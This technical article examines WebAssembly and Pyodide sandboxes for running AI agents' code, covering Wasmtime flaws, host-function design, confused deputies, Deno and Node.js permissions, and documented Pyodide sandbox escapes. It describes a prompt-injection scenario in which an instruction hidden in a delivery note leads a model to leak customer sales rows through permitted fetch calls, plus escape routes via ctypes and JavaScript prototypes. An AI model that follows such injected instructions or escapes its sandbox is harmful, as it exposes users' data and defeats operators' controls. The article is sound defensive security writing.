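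In CVE-2026-34941, Wasmtime checked whether a UTF-16 string fit in linear memory by comparing its length in two-byte units, instead of bytes, with the space available. Suppose a string starts 100 bytes before the end of the memory and the guest gives its length as 80 units. The check passes because 80 is less than 100, but the host then reads 160 bytes, 60 of them past the end. By default this also crashes the process. Without guard pages, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-34941*, the host could read its own data and pass it on as text.

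The third flaw could only cause a crash. UTF-16 text must start at an even address, and a guest that supplied an odd one could make the host panic, which is how a Rust program stops on an error it cannot handle (Docker's *CVE-2026-34942*). GitLab lists a similar panic from the same year, which a guest could cause by setting bits that the Component Model requires the runtime to ignore.

Updating was the only remedy for the string flaws. They affected only hosts that run untrusted components and let them exchange strings, so a server running CPython as a single preview 1 module was safe from them. That will change when CPython moves to WASI 0.3, because the boundary around every script will include Component Model code.

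### Granting access narrowly

The sales script needs to read one table and save its result. The host can create two directories for each run, one read-only with a copy of the table and one empty and writable, and delete both afterwards. Copying the table is safer than exposing a shared folder, because the new directory contains no old links or other customers' files. Neither directory should be inside the other, because of how overlapping preopens behave.

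A script with read-write access to the output directory can create symbolic links there, so a file called `result.csv` may be a link to something elsewhere on the server. The host's own code is not confined to the preopen. If it opens the file normally, it will follow the link and may send the customer the contents of a configuration file. The host should refuse to follow links when it collects results. If the result is just a few lines of text, the script can print it and doesn't need a writable directory.

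Wasmtime's command-line tool could not set read-only access, and in February 2024 neither could its Python bindings. A developer wrote that month, in a discussion archived in Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime*, that only the Rust interface had the option so far. Anyone whose application uses an old version of the bindings, or runs the tool as a separate program, should check what access it grants.

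The operating system can enforce the same rule independently. On Linux, an administrator can mount the input directory a second time as read-only and give the guest that mount. The kernel then blocks every write through it, even if Wasmtime has allowed the write. This would have stopped the truncation flaw. It would also have stopped the hard-link flaw, because Linux does not allow hard links or renames between mounts.

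A read-only mount would not have helped with the symbolic links, which led to files elsewhere on the disk. Guarding against those links requires giving the host process fewer permissions, for example by running it under a separate user account that can open only the directories for its runs. Mounts also require control of the machine. In a discussion in Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2024), a Wasmtime developer suggested mounts to a programmer who could not set them up because the application runs on other people's computers. The developer also suggested replacing WASI's file functions with the application's own. If these functions keep all files in memory, a script cannot reach the real disk, but the application's developers must then write that code correctly.

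Network access is easy to restrict. A preview 1 guest has no function for opening a connection. In later versions of WASI, Wasmtime refuses every address until the host permits some, and the host can omit the network functions if the guest does not import them. A single option permits all addresses, including databases and internal services that the server can reach but the public cannot, though few scripts need that much access. If the sales summary depends on today's exchange rates, the host can download them first and put them in the input directory next to the table.

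## Functions the application exposes to the guest

An agent's script often needs to do something that WASI's standard functions don't support, such as query the company's database or send a request to its order system. Developers write their own host functions for these tasks. If a host function is badly designed, a script can misuse it without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

### From registration to result

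To let the guest fetch the rows of a database table, a developer can write a function `read_table(name)` in the host's language and register it with the runtime under a two-part name, such as `app` and `read_table`. The guest module has to declare an import with the same name and parameter types. When Wasmtime instantiates the module, it looks up every import and returns an error if one is missing or has the wrong type, as Wasmtime's *Struct Linker* explains. The host can instead have Wasmtime define missing imports as functions that trap or return zero. Returning zero is riskier because C programs often treat zero as success, so a script might report that it had saved a result when it had not.

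The guest passes the table's name as an address in linear memory and a length, as WASI preview 1 does for paths. For `sales`, these might be 1,024 and 5. In the example in Wasmtime's *Struct Caller*, the host checks the range and then that the bytes are valid text. Both numbers arrive as signed integers, so the host also has to convert them to unsigned integers. Otherwise, an address above 2 GiB would look negative.

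A shorter example in rust-lang-nursery's *Define host functions for WebAssembly* has no explicit range check. Rust still prevents reads outside the guest's memory, but it does this by panicking, which might let a hostile guest crash the host instead of only ending its own run. In a host written in C, the same omission could let the guest read the host's memory.

A host function can return a number directly. For longer results, the guest can pass the address and size of an empty buffer. The host writes the data there if it fits and otherwise returns −1. *Host functions*, a guide for Erlang programmers, describes this convention. Alternatively, the host can call the guest's memory allocator to reserve space and check the address it returns. The runtime must do both when it passes strings between components.

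With the Component Model, the developer writes a function with ordinary typed parameters, and Wasmtime converts the values. The application no longer has to handle memory addresses, though the string flaws of April 2026 were in Wasmtime's own code for handling them.

### How micropython-wasm calls the host

Willison's sandbox, the Python package micropython-wasm, runs the small MicroPython interpreter as a 362 KB module in Wasmtime. Its 78 lines of C give the interpreter one function, `host.call`, for calling the application. This function takes the name of a host function and its arguments as JSON text.

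micropython-wasm's *MicroPython packaged in WASM for wasmtime* gives the example of a script that calls `add(2, 3)`. A wrapper inside the guest puts the two numbers into JSON and passes them to `host.call`. The package then looks up `add` among the functions that the developer has registered, runs it in the application's own Python process and sends back 5.

JSON can carry numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, but not live Python objects, so the script gets a copy of the data and nothing that leads to the rest of the host. Pyodide's bridge, by contrast, can pass live objects. By default, a reply is limited to 256 KiB. At 50 bytes per row, the 40,000-row sales table would be about 2 MB, so `read_table` would have to return it in parts or group the rows first. If a host function fails, the script receives the error's type and message. Database errors can contain server names or parts of a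 query, so it is safer to replace them with a neutral message.

The MicroPython build runs one program and exits, which loses all its variables. Willison wanted to keep them so that an agent could load a table in one step and analyse it in the next. In his solution, a loop inside the interpreter calls a host function, `__session_next__`, to get more code. The host keeps that call waiting on a background thread until code arrives, then returns the code as the result. The loop runs it, reports the outcome through a second host function and calls `__session_next__` again. The whole session is a single program run in Wasmtime, so the variables survive between steps.

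Wasmtime's fuel budget counts only executed instructions, so a host function that waits for a slow database needs a separate time limit. If the interpreter keeps variables between runs, a hostile script can redefine a function that later code will use. Willison's Datasette plugin, datasette-agent-micropython, limits this risk by giving each conversation its own interpreter, according to *Run Python code in a MicroPython/WASM sandbox*. It discards the interpreter after a trap or a timeout.

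LLM WASM Sandbox, the CPython package on PyPI, instead saves a script's variables and restores them for the next run. micropython-wasm also has an option that needs no waiting thread. It reruns all the earlier code, including every host call, before each new piece. In the documentation's example, a function meant to record one event records it twice. A function that places an order with a supplier would likewise place it twice.

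Willison released the package as an alpha and does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. According to its documentation, it is "not a complete security boundary by itself" for high-risk production use, and developers should consider running each job in a separate process with limits set by the operating system. MicroPython's WASI support is also experimental. The build normally includes a step that helps the interpreter's garbage collector find objects still in use, but this step failed, and the released module was built without it. The interpreter might therefore free an object too early, though the damage would stay inside the guest.

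Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox through the plugin, and it had not succeeded by the time he wrote. This is an anecdote about one model, and he does not describe what it tried. Its failure is also no evidence that functions other developers might add would be safe.

### Leaking data through permitted calls

Suppose the developer gives the sales script two host functions: `read_table(name)` and `fetch(url)`. The script uses `fetch` to load a web page and look up exchange rates. Both functions check every memory address and length correctly, and the compiler has no bugs.

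Suppose a customer types an instruction into a delivery note, and the model follows it. The model's script reads the sales table, puts some rows into a web address on the customer's server and calls `fetch`, which records the rows in that server's log. If each address holds 2,000 characters of data, sending the whole table takes about 1,000 calls, but a list of the 20 biggest buyers fits into one.

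The script never accessed memory outside the sandbox and called only functions the developer had allowed. *LACUNA* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' code before it runs, describes the same gap in access policies. A policy can list the resources a program may use, but it cannot control where information goes within a permitted operation.

Other kinds of sandbox have this problem too. The security firm Lasso found several vulnerabilities in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for the agent OpenClaw. As bdtechtalks reports in *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, the findings show that a sandbox alone cannot stop someone from manipulating an agent into leaking data.

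### The confused deputy

The example's second weakness is that the host function connects to the database with the application's password, which gives access to every customer's tables. If the script requests another company's table, the database returns the rows because the host function is authorized to read them, even though the script is not.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. In the 1970s, the computing service Tymshare had a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

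The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. The user would pass the compiler a handle to a file that the user could write, and the compiler would use that handle for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not pass a handle to it.

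A language model is a deputy too, since it can act on instructions from anyone whose text it reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but may never fully fix a language model, so they should limit the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

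Many existing tools could act as deputies. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and Singer, 2026) studied tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It recovered descriptions of 1,127 tools from 71 code repositories, and 886 of the tools (79%) declared a security-sensitive capability. Someone has to check how each of those tools uses its access, although declaring such a capability does not make a tool vulnerable.

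### Narrowing the functions

The simplest repair is to remove choices that the script doesn't need:

```python
# Broad: any table, with the application's password
def read_table(name):
    return app_db.read(name)

# Narrow: one table, with the current user's permissions
def read_sales():
    return user_db.read("sales_last_quarter")
```

With the second function, a script cannot name another company's table. The same approach works for the network. Instead of `fetch(url)`, the host can offer `exchange_rate(currency)`, check the currency against its own list and build the URL itself. A script could still encode information in its choice of currency. With 150 currencies, each call could carry about seven bits, which normally only the exchange-rate service would see.

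Some tasks need more freedom, so the host has to decide what to allow on each call. The Datasette plugin datasette-agent-micropython lets a script write its own database queries, but runs them read-only and with the current user's permissions. A script that follows an injected instruction therefore can't use the application's own permissions and can read only what that user could already read. It could still leak that data if it also had `fetch`.

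A policy can also take earlier calls into account. David C cites the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. In the sales example, the host could disable `fetch` as soon as the script has read the delivery notes, because strangers wrote them. The script would have to get its exchange rates before reading the notes.

If a script needs general web access, micropython-wasm recommends a function that accepts only listed destinations and limits redirects, waiting time and the size of replies. Without limits on redirects, an approved site can send the request to an unlisted one, possibly an internal service that only the server can reach. Broad entries also weaken the list. For example, anyone can rent storage under `amazonaws.com`, so allowing every address there also allows an attacker's.

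The host can keep passwords and access keys out of the guest. *Turn* (2026), a programming language for agents, uses Wasm modules called drivers to communicate with model providers. A driver has no imports. It returns a description of a web request with a placeholder for the key, and the host fills in the key, sends the request and passes the reply back. *Turn* concludes that a driver therefore cannot leak the key. That holds only if the host also restricts each key to a set destination. Otherwise, a hostile driver could describe a request to its own server, and the host, again a confused deputy, would send the key there.

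The AI assistant ironclaw also adds credentials on the host's side, and it scans outputs for secrets before returning them to the guest. The scan can catch a key that a service repeats in its reply, but it may miss a secret in an altered form.

The host should log every call outside the guest, where the script can't edit the record. A thousand requests with unusually long addresses would be easy to notice in that log. Failed calls are also worth logging because, as David C points out, attackers usually need several attempts. But a log alone does not stop the first successful leak.

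### One mediated call for every effect

Such checks are easier in ToolPro, a system by Liu and colleagues, because code reaches outside the sandbox through a single function, where the server can check and log every effect. The server compares each call's READ or WRITE label with its own label for the operation.

The server also uses the log to avoid the duplicate orders that rerunning code can cause. If a program fails halfway, a language model repairs it and the server runs it again from the start. When the repaired program repeats a WRITE call that has already succeeded, the server returns the logged result instead of repeating the operation. It performs READ calls again each time. If the repair has changed the arguments or order of completed WRITE calls, the server stops replaying logged results and the agent goes back to separate requests.

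Liu and colleagues compared ToolPro with an agent that sends one request at a time. Three of their tasks involved customer orders, and a fourth moved data between a file store and a note-taking service.

| Tasks | Measure | Separate requests | ToolPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three order tasks | average time | 30.16 s | 17.91 s |
| Three order tasks | accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| Two-service task | average time | 52.68 s | 24.54 s |
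| Two-service task | accuracy | 20% | 80% |

ToolPro's largest savings in time and traffic come from the two-service task. The accuracy figures come from few runs. With five runs per task, the usual number in the study, the rise from 20% to 80% would be from one success to four. In a separate test on the order tasks, turning off replay raised the average time from 17.92 to 21.45 seconds, and three of 15 runs had to go back to separate requests.

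Sending a whole program is not always faster, because the model has to write it and the server has to compile it. For a task with N calls, ToolPro estimates the time saved as

`(N − 1) × (network round trip + model's decision time) − time to build the program`

In one test with eight calls, ToolPro took 15.51 seconds with a program and 14.50 seconds with separate requests when each round trip took 1 millisecond. When each round trip took 2 seconds, the times were 17.51 and 30.50 seconds. ToolPro's programs are written in Rust and have to be compiled, which took about 5 seconds in a similar test. A Python sandbox avoids that delay because its interpreter is already compiled.

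Liu and colleagues did not test ToolPro against hostile programs. Its labels show whether a call changes data, but not who can see the data afterwards. One test workflow changes the visibility of notes. In a service with private notes, a correctly labelled WRITE call like this could make them public, so the server needs a separate rule to prevent it.

### Permissions for each tool

Microsoft's Wassette runs ready-made Wasm components in Wasmtime and offers them to agents as MCP tools (Microsoft, *Introducing Wassette*, 2025). It sets permissions separately for each tool, and a newly loaded component has no access to files, the network or environment variables. In Microsoft's example, an agent summarises a blog post using a component that loads web pages, and the user first has to approve access to the blog's domain.

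Wassette stores these decisions in a policy file for each component, which lists the permitted paths, hosts and environment variables. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* describes memory limits as a future capability. If a component needs an access key, the user can let it read the key from an environment variable. Unlike a driver in *Turn*, the component then holds the key itself, so the list of permitted hosts has to prevent it from sending the key elsewhere.

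Microsoft recommends granting permissions by asking the agent, which then calls one of Wassette's built-in tools to change the policy. This is convenient on a developer's own computer, but an injected instruction could get the agent to make the same change. The user's approval is then the main protection, but an agent working overnight has nobody to ask. On a server, it would be safer to set the policy in advance from the command line and withhold the permission tools from the agent.

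The separate policies also do not control what the agent does with a tool's results. If one component can read the sales table but has no network access, and another has network access but no files, the agent can still pass the first one's output to the second. The policy for the pair therefore has to account for both.

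## How Pyodide connects Python to a JavaScript host

A WASI guest starts with a short list of host functions, and the developer decides what to add. Pyodide's makers designed it for web pages, where a program must call JavaScript to show text or load data, so they gave Python access to all of JavaScript. Hood Chatham, a Pyodide maintainer, told CPython's developers that Python "needs to be able to access all JavaScript functionality" (Python Software Foundation, 2025). On a server, the consequences of this access depend on the JavaScript program that runs Pyodide.

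### One statement, from text to effect

Suppose the script that summarises last quarter's sales begins with this line:

```python
text = open("/data/sales.csv").read()
```

Emscripten compiles CPython into a Wasm module containing the compiled C code and a JavaScript support file, according to *PEP 776*, the official description of Python's Emscripten port (Chatham, 2025). The JavaScript file starts the module and implements its system calls, which are requests for files and other services that a program would normally send to the operating system.

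1. The application starts Pyodide inside a JavaScript process. The support code compiles the module, sets up a file system in memory and starts the interpreter. The application then copies the sales table into that file system as `/data/sales.csv`.
2. The application passes the script's text to CPython, which translates it into Python bytecode and executes it inside the module.
3. As in a WASI build, CPython's `open` ends in a call to one of the module's imports. Here the import runs Emscripten's JavaScript, which looks up the path.
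4. The file is a JavaScript object in the host's memory. The support code copies its bytes into the guest's linear memory.
5. CPython makes a Python string from the bytes and assigns it to `text`.

The operating system never receives a request for `/data/sales.csv`, and no such file has to exist on the server's disk.

The same line can also read the real disk. Under Node.js, Emscripten can mount a host directory in its file system, much as a WASI preopen does. Pyodide's command-line program mounts the entire host file system before Python starts, so that Python's usual package tools work. A developer who tests a hostile script with that program therefore has no file isolation.

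Pyodide also loads packages at run time. In a browser, it downloads a wheel (a prebuilt Python package), unpacks it into the in-memory file system and loads its compiled parts next to the interpreter. It repeats this at every start. Pyodide's maintainers used to build and host more than 300 packages themselves and reviewed each new one by hand. Since June 2026, package authors can publish Pyodide wheels directly to PyPI, Python's public package index, as Willison (2026) reports in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*. A server that lets scripts install any package therefore accepts compiled code that Pyodide's maintainers have not reviewed. Loading a fixed set of packages before the script starts is safer.

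Python's C code sometimes needs JavaScript even for an ordinary function call. Many packages define C functions with one parameter that CPython calls with two arguments. The extra argument is harmless on most processors, but Wasm's `call_indirect` traps if the function's type doesn't match the call. Pyodide's developers first sent such calls through JavaScript, which accepts missing and extra arguments. The interpreter now checks the function's type with a newer Wasm instruction and adjusts the arguments itself. It uses the slower JavaScript route only where the engine lacks that instruction.

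### The bridge between Python and JavaScript

The in-memory file system gives a script little power. The bridge, which lets Python use JavaScript objects directly, gives it much more. In a web page, these two lines change the title of the browser tab:

```python
import js
js.document.title = "Last quarter"
```

The `js` module is JavaScript's global scope, the names available to all JavaScript code in that environment. When the script reads `js.document`, it receives a JSProxy, a Python object that forwards every operation to the underlying JavaScript object. The assignment converts the text to a JavaScript string and sets the page's title. *PEP 818* (Chatham, 2025), which proposes adding the core of this bridge to standard Python, compares it with `os`, Python's module for operating-system functions. The bridge also includes `run_js`, a function that runs JavaScript source text.

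Simple values cross the bridge as copies, while most other objects stay where they are and the other language gets a proxy:

| Python value | What JavaScript receives |
|---|---|
| text, true or false | the equivalent JavaScript value |
| whole number below 2^53 | an ordinary number |
| larger whole number | a `bigint`, JavaScript's type for large whole numbers |
| `None` | `undefined` |
| list, dictionary, tuple or function | a PyProxy, which forwards operations to the Python object |
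| JSProxy | the original JavaScript object |

When Python calls a JavaScript function, Pyodide converts the arguments, creates any PyProxies it needs, runs the function and converts the result. It then destroys those proxies, unless the result depends on them. If the function throws an error, Python gets an exception.

Pyodide destroys the proxies itself because each language has its own garbage collector, and neither tracks how much memory the other is using. Chatham tested a program that repeatedly passed a 4 MB image to JavaScript. With immediate clean-up, its memory use stayed at 57 MB. When he left the clean-up to JavaScript's garbage collector, memory use grew to the 4 GB maximum within minutes and the program failed.

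Live proxies also create security problems that copied data does not:

- A script can change an object that the application passes to it, and the application will see the change.
- If the application's JavaScript reads a property of a PyProxy, it may run Python code that the script defined. The value can differ between the moment the application checks it and the moment it uses it.
- A JSProxy keeps its JavaScript object in memory, outside the guest's linear memory. A limit on linear memory does not count it.

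Passing JSON text in both directions, as micropython-wasm does, avoids these problems for data the application exchanges on purpose, but it does not remove `js` or `run_js`.

The global scope also limits the protection gained by starting a new interpreter for each customer, which is the usual advice. Each time Emscripten's support code starts, it creates a separate copy of CPython with its own linear memory. But copies in the same JavaScript environment share its global scope, so one customer's script can leave a value there that the next customer's script can read. A server with many customers should therefore start a new process as well as a new interpreter for each one.

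### In a browser and on a server

A browser treats a page's JavaScript as untrusted and blocks it from accessing the user's files and other programs. The same restrictions apply to Python code that acts through the bridge. NVIDIA's proposal to run agents' code in the user's browser relies on these restrictions. The agent's code can still do what the page can do, such as read the page's text or send requests to the site as the user, so the page should not contain anything the code must not read.

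On a server, the `js` module contains whatever the JavaScript host provides. In an online discussion of *PEP 818*, its author noted that Node.js and the major browsers each have a different global scope. JavaScript in Node.js can normally do anything its process can, including opening files, starting other programs and reading environment variables. The spreadsheet program Grist ran Python formulas in Pyodide on Node.js, which, according to Vulners' public notice *CVE-2026-24002 pyodide sandbox option is insecure*, "does not have a useful sandbox".

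Deno gives scripts fewer powers by default. Its operator grants access with flags such as `--allow-read` for files, `--allow-net` for the network, `--allow-env` for environment variables and `--allow-run` for starting programs. Willison (2026), in *Deno is joining Cloudflare*, calls the permission system a favourite feature because it can restrict a script to specific files, folders and network hosts.

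Node.js has had an optional permission model since version 20 in April 2023, and its developers declared it stable in version 22.13 in January 2025. According to Willison, it resembles Deno's, except that it can turn network access on or off but cannot limit it to particular hosts. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) describes Node.js as having no permission model, which is true only of its default behaviour.

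| Host | Files that its JavaScript can open | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | none on the user's disk, unless the user selects them | web requests, under the browser's rules |
| Node.js, default | all that the process's user account can open | any address that the server can reach |
| Node.js with permissions on | those the operator allows | all or nothing |
| Deno | those the operator allows | hosts the operator allows |

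The sales script needs no network, so either permission system could block network access completely. The difference matters for a script that needs to contact only an exchange-rate service. Under Node.js, the operator would have to enforce that restriction elsewhere, for example in a firewall.

Both systems check permissions inside the process that the attacker is trying to control, so hostile JavaScript that exploits a flaw in V8 may be able to bypass the checks. Node's documentation, as otterley quotes it in a Hacker News comment, warns against using `node:vm`, a module that runs JavaScript with a separate global scope, for untrusted code. The warning is relevant to developers who might run Pyodide in that module. The permission model is a different feature, but it would also be unwise to use it as the only protection against a hostile script.

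Deno's permissions protect the host only if the operator withholds them. Tokarev and Pearl describe an agent framework that started Deno with `--allow-run` so that agents could use tools. Any script that reached Deno's JavaScript could then start programs outside Deno, where its other flags did not restrict them. They also report that one Deno-based sandbox exposed a C function for running commands, and that `--allow-run` did not govern this function because the call went through Emscripten's emulation of system calls. They do not report that the function ran a command on the server, but the finding is a good reason to test Deno's flags against the Pyodide build in use.

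Willison's *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno* shows a common way to use Deno from a Python application. The application starts Deno as a separate process and sends it the script through standard input. Deno loads Pyodide, runs the script and returns the result through standard output. The application's variables stay in its own process, so they are not in Deno's JavaScript environment if a script escapes into it. The operator can deny Deno access to the network, environment variables and other programs, and allow it to read only the directory containing Pyodide's files.

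### The imports that run JavaScript

Wasm's memory protection works the same way in all of these hosts, but it does not limit what an imported function does when the guest calls it. Emscripten's standard interface, unlike WASI, includes functions that accept JavaScript as text and run it in the host. If a script can call one of them, it can use everything the host's JavaScript can use without breaking Wasm's rules.

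Pyodide's `jsglobals` option replaces the contents of the `js` module. By default the module contains the JavaScript global scope, according to Pyodide's *JavaScript API*. A developer can instead supply an object with only a few harmless functions. But Pyodide's *Python API* lists a second default module, `pyodide_js`, which gives scripts access to Pyodide's own JavaScript interface.

In the products that Tokarev and Pearl tested, Python code could also run JavaScript without either module. The standard `ctypes` module could call C functions, including Emscripten's functions for running JavaScript. The developers had blocked certain Python modules but had not accounted for this route. Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing `ctypes` where scripts do not need it and building Pyodide without the dangerous Emscripten functions. Even with these changes, they advise running Pyodide in a separate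 process restricted by the operating system.

Even a build without those functions contains the bridge. It is implemented in C and has to be part of the interpreter itself, according to the online discussion of PEP 818. A script that exploits a memory error in CPython could try to call the bridge's imports directly, regardless of which modules Python allows it to import. To remove that risk, a developer would have to build an interpreter without the bridge or make the host's JavaScript powerless.

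### What the maintainers promise

Pyodide's maintainers have described the platform as a sandbox in fairly strong terms. Chatham wrote in PEP 776 that Emscripten offers "a secure way" to run untrusted Python code and packages. Chatham's short section on security in PEP 818 adds only that the bridge improves support for "one of the few fully sandboxed platforms" for Python. According to EuroPython's *Python Everywhere* (2026), a talk at the July 2026 conference included "safe code execution for AI" among Pyodide's uses.

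These statements are reasonable for a browser but too broad for a server. PEP 776 is mainly about CPython's own Emscripten build, which has no bridge to JavaScript. Even so, that build's file access depends on which directories the host mounts, and PEP 776 also describes the Pyodide command that mounts all of them. PEP 818 would add the bridge to standard Python, but its security section does not distinguish a browser tab from a Node.js process that holds a database password.

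Recent releases have made the bridge more convenient without restricting it. In 2025, Pyodide stopped converting JavaScript's `null` to Python's `None` and gave it a separate value, according to NewReleases' *github pyscript/pyscript 2025.8.1*. The June 2026 release improved the handling of large integers, array-like objects and resources that need closing, according to agriyakhetarpal's *Pyodide 314.0*. It also added experimental support for network sockets under Node.js. Operators who relied on Python's socket functions not working there should retest them after updating.

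PEP 818 was still a draft in late November 2026, and its target had moved from Python 3.15 to 3.16. It would rename the `js` module to `jstypes.global_this`, and Pyodide plans to support both names for a time. A filter that blocks only the old name would miss the new one.

### The end of Deno's development

On 9 October 2026, Deno announced that its entire team was joining Cloudflare. Deno's creator, Ryan Dahl, promised another year of monthly releases with bug fixes and security updates, after which the team will stop developing the Deno runtime. Deno will remain open source, and Dahl invited others to continue it. The company's hosting service, Deno Deploy, will close after six months. Cloudflare (2026) confirmed the move the same day and said the purpose was to make it easier for developers to host its Workers platform themselves.

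Dahl, who also created Node.js, explained the decision in a Hacker News comment that Willison quotes. Deno's users wanted compatibility with Node.js, so Deno had to behave more and more like it. Dahl no longer thought marginal gains, including those in security, justified a separate runtime.

Systems that rely on Deno's permissions will stop getting the promised updates around October 2027. The permission flags will keep working after that, but Deno contains V8, where attackers regularly find new flaws. Unless someone else takes over the releases, a flaw that Google has fixed in Chrome could stay open in Deno indefinitely. Monthly updates may already be too slow for some flaws, since attackers were using the V8 flaw of September 2026 before Google released a patch. Operators would benefit from asking how quickly Deno will publish urgent fixes during the remaining year.

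Less than a year before the announcement, Grist's developers had moved its Python formulas from Node.js to Deno to fix a sandbox escape. They and others in the same position could wait for a new group to maintain Deno, but there may not be one. They could return to Node.js, turn on its permission model, and use a firewall to control which network hosts it can reach. They could also use the operating system to restrict the whole JavaScript process, which would protect the server under either runtime. Deno Sandbox, Deno's own product for running untrusted code from AI agents, uses Linux virtual machines.

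## Pyodide sandboxes that failed, and how they were repaired

On 7 August 2026, at the DEF CON 34 security conference in Las Vegas, Tokarev and Pearl presented escapes from seven products that ran Python in Pyodide. Of these, n8n automates office workflows, and Grist is a spreadsheet with Python formulas. Terrarium, smolagents and langchain-sandbox run code for AI agents. stlite packages data dashboards as web pages or desktop applications, and cibuildwheel builds and tests Python packages. The study did not cover an eighth product, mcp-run-python, but advisories from 2026 describe two flaws in it.

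After finding the n8n and Grist flaws, researchers at Cyera searched public code for other projects that embed Pyodide and restrict it from within Python. They found more projects than they tested. The seven failures out of seven show that several unrelated teams had made the same mistake, but they aren't a failure rate for Pyodide in general, because the researchers were looking for a design they already knew how to defeat.

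### The same gap seven times

The teams assumed that a script is harmless if it cannot import certain modules. A typical blocklist contains `os`, `subprocess` (which starts other programs) and `js` (which gives access to the host's JavaScript). According to Tokarev and Pearl, all seven products restricted imports or certain Python functions, although their accounts of stlite and cibuildwheel describe no such restrictions.

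All seven also left `ctypes` available. Scripts can use this foreign-function module to call Emscripten's functions for running JavaScript in the host, and the blocklists did not cover these calls.

### Why a list of forbidden names fails

A blocklist checks module names. It can refuse `import os`, but it doesn't remove `os` from the interpreter. CPython loads `os` for its own use at startup, and many other standard modules hold references to it, so blocking the import closes only one route to the module.

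Python has many other routes because it is a reflective language, meaning a running program can examine its own parts. A program can look up a value's type, how that type relates to other types, and which names a function uses. Debuggers and testing tools depend on these features, but a hostile script can use them to get from something the sandbox allows to something it has blocked.

A developer could try to block those routes too, but would have to find them all. The routes change with the version of Python or Pyodide and with the libraries the application has loaded, so a complete list may become incomplete after the next update. Tokarev and Pearl warn that closing one known route does not prove that the others are closed. The maintainers of PandasAI had a similar experience when their first fix blocked the reported example but NVIDIA found another.

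Even a perfect blocklist of Python names would leave the underlying C functions reachable. For example, Python's function for running a system command is a thin wrapper around a C function. Deleting the wrapper leaves the C function in the compiled module, where `ctypes` can call it.

Tokarev and Pearl recommend a list of permitted modules, which is better than a list of forbidden ones because anything new is blocked until somebody approves it, but the check still runs inside the interpreter that the hostile script is using. Permissions enforced by the operating system avoid this weakness, because the script can't change what the process may open by altering Python's objects.

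### Escapes into Node.js

n8n connects business applications. A workflow might take each new order from a web shop and enter it in the accounts, and users could add a step written in Python, which n8n ran in Pyodide inside Node.js. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) explains that any logged-in user who could create or edit workflows could run commands on the server with n8n's own privileges. n8n needs the passwords and access keys of every system it connects, so one employee with editing rights could have obtained credentials for the whole company's systems. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, see that trust across connected systems as the main danger.

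The n8n developers replaced Pyodide with a task runner, a separate program that executes users' code with ordinary Python. According to their advisory, which Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* reproduces, the task runner was optional in version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0.0. The release notes for 2.0.0, n8n's *2.0.0 (2025-12-08)* (2025), include the entry "Make Pyodide unrunnable".

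Most users were still exposed after October 2025, the date Tokarev and Pearl give for this repair. OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) lists every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0 as vulnerable, so a company that had installed the version with the optional runner but had not changed two settings was exposed until December.

In Grist, the attacker did not need an account on the server, because people open spreadsheets that others have made. A malicious document could start any program on the server if the operator had selected Pyodide as the sandbox, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Grist's developers received the report on 30 December 2025 and released version 1.7.9 on 20 January 2026, according to the timeline in *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026). The new version runs Pyodide under Deno by default, but an operator can switch Deno off with a single setting, which brings back the original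 risk.

Grist's developers had long recommended gVisor for production servers and offered Pyodide for machines where gVisor cannot run. Much of Tokarev's *Cellbreak* warns about an attacker taking over a hosted service that evaluates many customers' formulas, but near the end it reports that Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, which weakens the warning. The people at risk were those who ran their own servers and had chosen Pyodide, and nobody has published a count of them.

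### Terrarium's two flaws

Terrarium is the closest of these products to the sandbox a sales-summary agent would need. Cohere's developers ran Terrarium's Node.js process in a Docker container and used Pyodide's `jsglobals` option to replace the host's global scope with a few harmless objects.

One of those objects was a stand-in for `document`, which in a browser represents the page. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) traces the first flaw, CVE-2026-5752, to how the developers created this stand-in. Like any ordinary JavaScript object, it inherited properties from a common base object, and a script could follow these to the real global scope and then to Node's functions. JavaScript is reflective too, so hiding names failed for the same reason as in Python. Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI tools.

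Escaped code ran as root, the administrator account, but was still inside the container. The CVE record describes root privileges "on a host process", which here means a process in the container, not the whole machine. According to CERT Coordination Center, an attacker could still reach environment variables, databases and internal services on the container's network, and might also be able to escape the container.

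Tokarev and Pearl had reported a separate flaw, now CVE-2026-61522, that used the `ctypes` route. The replacement global scope did not block it, because that route does not pass through the `js` module. Cohere fixed the `document` problem in version 1.0.1, did not fix the `ctypes` problem, and archived the project.

Published advice on Terrarium is inconsistent. The Hacker News reported that a patch was unlikely because nobody maintained the project any longer, but Cohere then released one. CERT Coordination Center says that Cohere's end-of-life notice will tell users to install 1.0.1 or switch to an alternative. It names 1.0.1 as the fix for CVE-2026-5752, but GCVE (2026) lists that version as affected. Either way, 1.0.1 contains the `ctypes` flaw, so only switching to an alternative avoids both flaws.

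### Escapes into Deno

smolagents is Hugging Face's library for agents that write their actions as Python code. By default, it ran that code in a restricted local executor, but a developer could choose a Wasm executor, which started Deno as a separate process and loaded Pyodide there. This is the framework that gave Deno permission to start other programs, and it did so by default.

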